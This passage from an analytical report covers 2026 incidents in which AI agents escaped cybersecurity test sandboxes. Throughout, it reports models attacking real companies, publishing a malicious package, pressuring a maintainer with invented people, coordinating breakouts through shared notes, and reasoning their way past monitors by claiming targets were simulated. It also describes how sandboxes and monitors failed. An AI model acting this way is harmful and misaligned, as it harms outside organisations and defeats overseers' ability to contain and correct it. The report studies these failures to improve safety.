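| Model | Harm | Reaction to signs that the target was real |
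|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of live data | Its reasoning acknowledged a real company, but it carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's credentials | Its reasoning repeatedly concluded that everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's online application | It stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real |
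| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in the same depth |

The first three incidents, the earliest of which happened in April, went unnoticed for up to about three months. The fourth happened in January and wasn't discovered until August. The two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

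Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of them. Sampling can show how a model usually behaves but is poor at finding rare, serious events.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. On this view, the models attacked real systems mainly because they had false information.

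The September assessment puts more of the blame on the models. It identifies biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

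Results for the other models were mixed. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had looked the most responsible in July because it stopped by itself, but it kept going in most reruns, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims in its July report about what Claude believed. That criticism is fair, and it applies to anyone who investigates an incident by reading a model's reasoning. The company still says none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. The models' behaviour can also be part of the explanation, because the configuration mistake made the break-ins possible but the models carried them out.

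### Anthropic's repairs

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and added a program that watches for attempts to leave a test environment. When the program detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked its recent tests and found several misconfigured sandboxes, none of which had led to harm outside the sandbox.

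Outside testers must now commit to similar rules. They keep test environments off the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and write limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false.

In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's confidence in monitoring written reasoning therefore warrants some caution, since the method works less well when a model has reasoned its way to a false belief.

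### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access by design

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and that boundary held. To limit what the agents did on the internet, AISI relied on the task description and the models' training. The prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack, but contained no rules for using the internet. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved.

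In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on somebody's vigilance. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, far sooner than in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

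AISI partly blames its own set-up, because an error in some prompts made the task seem impossible without going beyond its limits. But agents also overstepped those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't explain every case.

Anthropic first responded that the case showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, the company was describing its model's conduct as severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

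Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) reached a similar view by replaying the scenario in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model describes the situation as a test in its reasoning. By that standard, Anthropic's July explanation was too generous to its models.

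AISI is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It also checks that tasks are solvable. These changes follow the principle, stated in its October follow-up (AISI, 2026), that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By early August, AISI had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

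### Do newer models cross boundaries less often?

Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

Anthropic found a larger drop in a different test, which put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, so the improvement isn't limited to one model.

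The 30% and the 3.1% come from different tests and don't form a trend. An agent with no legitimate way to finish its task has a stronger reason to cross a boundary than one that merely comes across a credential. Anthropic is tentative about why the models improved. It found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment training reduced that reasoning.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside tests. In Anthropic's recreation of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5.2 states more often than other recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, an early version of the model considered that it might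 be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Even if the 3.1% is accurate, 1,000 runs in a sandbox with the same weaknesses would lead to about 31 crossings, compared with about 390 at 39%. The improvement is large, but developers run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times, and one successful run put a malicious package on 15 real systems.

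## Which industrial failures recur with AI agents, and where does the comparison break down?

People can describe almost any accident as a failed barrier, so a robot death and an AI incident may sound alike without having much in common. A stricter test is to ask what would have corrected the failed assumption in each case. If the same kind of correction would have helped in both, the cases are alike in their causes, and otherwise only in how they are described.

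The table applies this test to the seven assumptions that failed in the robot deaths.

| Assumption | Does the failure recur? | Robot death | AI incident | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs to be inside while the power is on | Partly | South Korea | UK AI Security Institute | Causal |
| A machine standing still will stay still | Not so far | Warehouse worker | None | Possible |
| The isolation people rely on is really in place | Fully | Elsea | Anthropic | Causal |
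| Neighbouring machines cannot enter | Fully | Holbrook | OpenAI | Causal |
| A crossing will be detected in time | Fully | Die-cast operator | Anthropic, OpenAI | Causal |
| The machine can tell a person from a workpiece | Hardly | South Korea | Anthropic | Mostly verbal |
| Someone will notice and be able to stop it | Partly | Williams, Urada | Anthropic, OpenAI | Causal for noticing only |

### Working with the barrier open

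The man who died in South Korea was testing a robot that had to be powered for the test. The UK AI Security Institute's agents needed internet access to download their tools. Neither job could be done with the barrier closed, so each needed a restricted mode of working. Robot programmers already have such a mode, in which the robot moves at low speed and they use an enabling device. The institute is now building one.

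The failure recurs only in part, because no one is inside a robot cell for most of the day and a factory can treat entry as an exception. An office agent can reach its user's files and accounts whenever it runs, so it needs the restricted mode all the time. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends this for agents that control laboratory instruments. It treats the agent as a fallible operator and recommends building limits on travel, speed and exposure into the firmware or control software, so that they apply whatever the agent requests.

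### An agent that looks idle

The driverless forklift in Washington State looked stopped but was waiting for its path to clear. Agents such as OpenClaw also spend much of their time waiting. Pirch and colleagues explain that these agents run in an endless loop and start work when an event occurs, such as a message or a scheduled trigger. A user who sees no activity may wrongly assume that the task is over.

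That mistake did not cause any of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or the institute. OpenAI's agents got back online after the July outage only because staff had restarted the tests. The danger is still real for agents that run on a schedule. As with the forklift, the fix would be to disable whatever can restart the machine before relying on it to stay still.

### Isolation that nobody checked

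Regina Elsea entered a robot cell where nobody had hung a lockout padlock. Anthropic's models ran in a test environment that was supposed to be offline but wasn't. In both cases, a check beforehand would have revealed the problem. The US lockout rule also requires a company and its outside contractors to tell each other about their procedures, and Anthropic and its supplier missed a similar step.

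The check is harder with software. A worker can list a machine's few energy sources, but a computer can have connections that nobody remembers. Anthropic therefore asks outside testers to let the model look for a way out of the sandbox before an evaluation begins. The testers do this under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

### Openings between neighbours

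The robot that killed Wanda Holbrook reached through an opening meant for passing parts between zones, much as OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service meant for fetching software. In both cases, the designers had separated the zones but left a shared opening, and had thought mainly about its intended use. The repairs were also similar. After Holbrook's death, opening any door shut down all the zones involved, and OpenAI added controls to keep one compromised service from exposing the rest.

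Parisel's method for mapping agents could find such openings in advance. It assumes that one agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads. By that rule, OpenAI's sandboxes were connected from the start. Parisel also treats every direct link between agents as two-way, because a reply can carry instructions as easily as a request can.

The repair may not last as long with agents, because an agent that finds one opening closed may look for another. The robot from the next zone was only following its program, so reprogramming it was enough to keep it out.

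### Detection that comes too late

The die-cast operator in Michigan entered where no sensor could detect him. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap because it reviewed only a sample of transcripts. Wider coverage would have helped in both cases. At OpenAI, an alert arrived on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. A light curtain avoids that problem because its signal stops the robot without anyone having to decide.

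The timing condition for light curtains also applies to agents. OpenAI's new rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. That is fast enough for an attack that takes days, like the one on Hugging Face, but one agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Only a check that holds the tool call before it runs could prevent a deletion that fast.

### Mistaking a real target for an exercise

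According to the first reports from South Korea, the robot mistook a man for a box of peppers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during what was supposed to be an exercise. The parallel between the two cases is weak. The robot apparently had no means of detecting a person, so a better sensor might have saved the man. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real but carried on, and better recognition doesn't help if the model doesn't act on it.

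Prompt injection is closer to the sensor problem, because the agent mistakes material it is working on for an instruction. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the text the model works from. The model then has no reliable way to tell them apart.

### Noticing and stopping

Kenji Urada's colleagues were nearby but didn't know how to stop the robot. The people running AI tests have known how to stop them. The UK institute stopped all its runs within an hour of an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped theirs in June.

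With AI agents, people have again failed to notice incidents, and for longer. Robert Williams lay undiscovered for 30 minutes, while Anthropic's first three incidents went unnoticed for up to about three months. Someone eventually finds an injured worker, but people may never notice that data was copied, because the original is untouched and an agent may be able to edit the log that would reveal the copying. A locked gate works even if nobody is watching, so Verma (2026) goes a little too far in arguing, in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, that people can't contain what they can't see. But nobody can repair a boundary without knowing that it has failed.

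### What robot cells never had to withstand

A robot arm doesn't look for gaps in its fence, but an AI agent can, which makes it much more likely to find one. Suppose a gap opens only when three settings, each with 100 possible values, are all correct. A random combination has a one-in-a-million chance of working. But if the system visibly reacts to each correct setting, an agent can test the settings one at a time and find the combination in at most 300 tries. Agents often get this kind of feedback from error messages.

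According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the search at OpenAI began on 8 May, when an agent without internet access received an ordinary spreadsheet task that required online files. The task was impossible as written, so the agent tried the shared service, one of the few tools it had. In factories, only people search for workarounds like this, whereas with agents the machine itself does the searching, and it may do so in thousands of runs.

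Copies of an agent can also share what they find. On 12 May, another OpenAI agent needed a missing file and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. Robots on a production line also exchange signals, but only ones that a programmer has defined.

Suppose each of 1,200 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and on average 1.2 of them get out. If one that succeeds can tell the others how, all 1,200 may get out. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention that OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

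A robot cell endangers people within a few metres, most of whom work there and can see the fence. Agents can do harm much further away, as with Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Other industries have faced this problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes Bhopal, India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people living nearby, among the disasters that AI developers should learn from. On this point, the rules for chemical plants may be a better guide than those for robots.

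A steel fence is equally strong whatever is inside, but a capable model may find flaws in a software boundary by studying it. Defenders can use the same ability, as Anthropic does when it has its own models attack its sandboxes so that staff can repair the flaws first. Its review of recent internal tests found that models had exploited configuration mistakes but that none had broken through the sandbox software, so misconfiguration has been the bigger problem, at least for Anthropic.

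Failure rates can also change abruptly from one model to the next, whereas a robot's brakes wear gradually and measurably. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model in 80 flawed environments, where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its sandbox and attack infrastructure. The same model without this training misbehaved less.

### Why reliability figures don't carry over

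Performance levels describe how often parts fail by chance, but software fails systematically, meaning that a failure has a definite cause and recurs until someone changes the design. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes this distinction between random and systematic failures from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

Existing safety standards set no probability targets for software itself, according to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argues that methods designed for random hardware failures don't suit AI because they don't uncover the design problems that cause AI failures.

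Developers could try to measure an agent's failure rate directly. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of getting through *t* hours without one is e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, a tester needs a failure-free run of

*t* ≥ ln(20) / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

Performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so demonstrating it through failure-free operation takes about 3 million hours, or 340 years. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the requirement at 3 million to 300 million failure-free hours, depending on the safety level, and notes that these are hard to accumulate.

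Agents can accumulate the hours easily, since 1,000 copies could finish in 125 days. But the result applies only while the model, its instructions and its tasks stay the same. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in a different set-up, so hours in one set-up may be of little use for predicting behaviour in another.

Some engineers defend a limited use of probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) is about software that detects signs in images. The software always gives the same output for the same image, but the paper treats its errors as random because the images arrive at random. This is reasonable if the test images resemble those the software will process in use.

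The comparison with industrial robots breaks down when an attacker chooses the input. Ray (2026) shows in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a checker's error rate on ordinary cases doesn't carry over to attacks. Ray also points out that blocking a tool call changes what the agent tries next, so figures measured without the checker may not apply once it is in place.

Reliability figures still apply to the hardware around an agent. If an agent takes control of a robot arm, the relay that cuts the arm's power wears out no faster than before, unless the agent triggers it more often.

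### What undecidability rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that containing a machine far more intelligent than people is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on a result by the mathematician Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. It works as follows:

1. Take any program and its input.
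2. Write a new program that first runs the original one in isolation and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when the original one stops.
4. A checker that could always recognise harmful programs could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

The proof depends on defining containment as a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A checker that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but would fail the second requirement. A sandbox with no connections doesn't require predicting what a program will do. The proof therefore rules out only a perfect checker, which is much less than the paper's title implies.

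It also can't show whether a particular sandbox has a flaw. Anthropic's incidents resulted from an open internet connection, and OpenAI's resulted from flaws in a shared service. People could have found both without solving an undecidable problem.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) makes the limits more precise. Suppose a program must never open a safe. Seeing it open the safe proves a violation, but no amount of watching proves that it never will. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Certifying this program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unsolved when the paper appeared in November.

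With a time limit, someone can answer the question by running the program in a sandbox until the time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster than running the program this way.

Hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random and excluded those whose behaviour remained unresolved. Only 1.6% of the rest were unsafe, and watching the first 128 steps caught all of them. This is reassuring about accidental errors but not about an agent trying to get past a check, because the hard cases are the ones someone constructs on purpose.

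In practice, a gatekeeper needs only a list it can check that includes everything it must allow and nothing harmful. It doesn't have to judge every program. A refund tool that accepts only one order number and a maximum amount provides such a list, but it refuses some harmless requests. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), every containment method must likewise give up generality, a time limit on checking, or exactness. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't avoid this, because a supervisor with equally general abilities would need supervision too.

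The wording of a rule affects whether anyone can verify it. "Make a backup before the first deletion" is easy to confirm from a record of events, while "never lose data" is not. In a similar example from Ray, a check on tool calls can enforce a daily spending cap but can't guarantee that a confirmation follows every payment, because the money has already been sent by the time the confirmation fails to arrive.

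### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, explains accidents as a loss of control over how people, machines and organisations interact, so in her view an accident can happen even if no part has failed. Holbrook's death was nearly such a case, since the power and the walls behaved as programmed, although a sensor gave a false reading.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and an accurate understanding of how it works. OpenAI's staff could stop the tests, but the software that monitors a model's reasoning wasn't running, and the staff misunderstood how the shared service worked. Looking for gaps like these explains more than looking for one faulty part.

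Another of Leveson's lessons is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. At Ajin, where Elsea worked, skipping the padlocks had become normal long before her death. The UK institute kept relying on a risk judgement it had made for weaker models.

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI a contradiction in terms, because safety depends on how and where people use a system. Khlaaf similarly separates safety from alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still harm others. Khlaaf proposes that developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, so that assessors can look for hazards within them. Defining those conditions is practical for an agent that handles refunds but much harder for a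 general assistant.

Researchers have adapted STPA for AI. STPA is Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes combining it with controls on how information flows between an agent's tools. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), doing the analysis in advance would speed up the response to an incident.

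The method has limits. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that people disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) leaves open whether its framework would apply to AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities.

Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for treating safety as a property of the model. The criticism is fair when a developer relies on a benchmark score, but a model is an unusual component. In Anthropic's experiment, flawed training environments made a model dangerous although nothing around it changed. OpenAI got its hundredfold reduction by changing the instructions and software around its models. Each result is hard to explain by looking only at the model or only at its surroundings.

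### Should containment or alignment carry the main load?

Some commentators blamed the break-ins of 2026 on the test environments. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes them to flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues that structural limits should be the foundation of safety, supplemented by measures aimed at a model's behaviour. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that failures as different as prompt injection and misused tools often share a structural cause. If so, better separation would help against many of them at once. Containment is also practical because engineers can test a boundary without knowing why a model acts as it does.

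The case for alignment starts with the harm an agent can do through actions its confinement permits. For example, an agent that is allowed to send emails can send a harmful one. Anthropic writes that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

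*On Controllability of AI* (2020) considers containment unlikely to hold a powerful system, though it relies partly on a consensus among researchers, which is weaker evidence than a demonstrated escape. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a common worry in the AI safety community that agents will learn to reason covertly. This may make alignment harder, and it would weaken any monitoring that depends on reading a model's reasoning.

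How much to rely on containment depends on what the agent needs to reach. In tests of dangerous abilities, containment should be the main safeguard, because the tester decides what the agent can reach and has often switched off other safeguards. An agent that handles a company's email or refunds can do most of its harm within its permissions, so safety depends more on how the model behaves and on the people who review important actions.

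Training and the boundary can each partly make up for the other's failures. If a model tries to cross its boundary in 39% of runs and 1% of those attempts succeed, there are about four crossings in 1,000 runs. If better training cuts the attempt rate to 3.1%, the improvement Anthropic measured in one test, crossings fall to about 0.3 per 1,000 runs. But a more capable model may also succeed more often. If its success rate rose from 1% to about 13%, there would again be about four crossings. Developers therefore need to retest and strengthen the boundary for each more capable model, even if it tries to cross less often.
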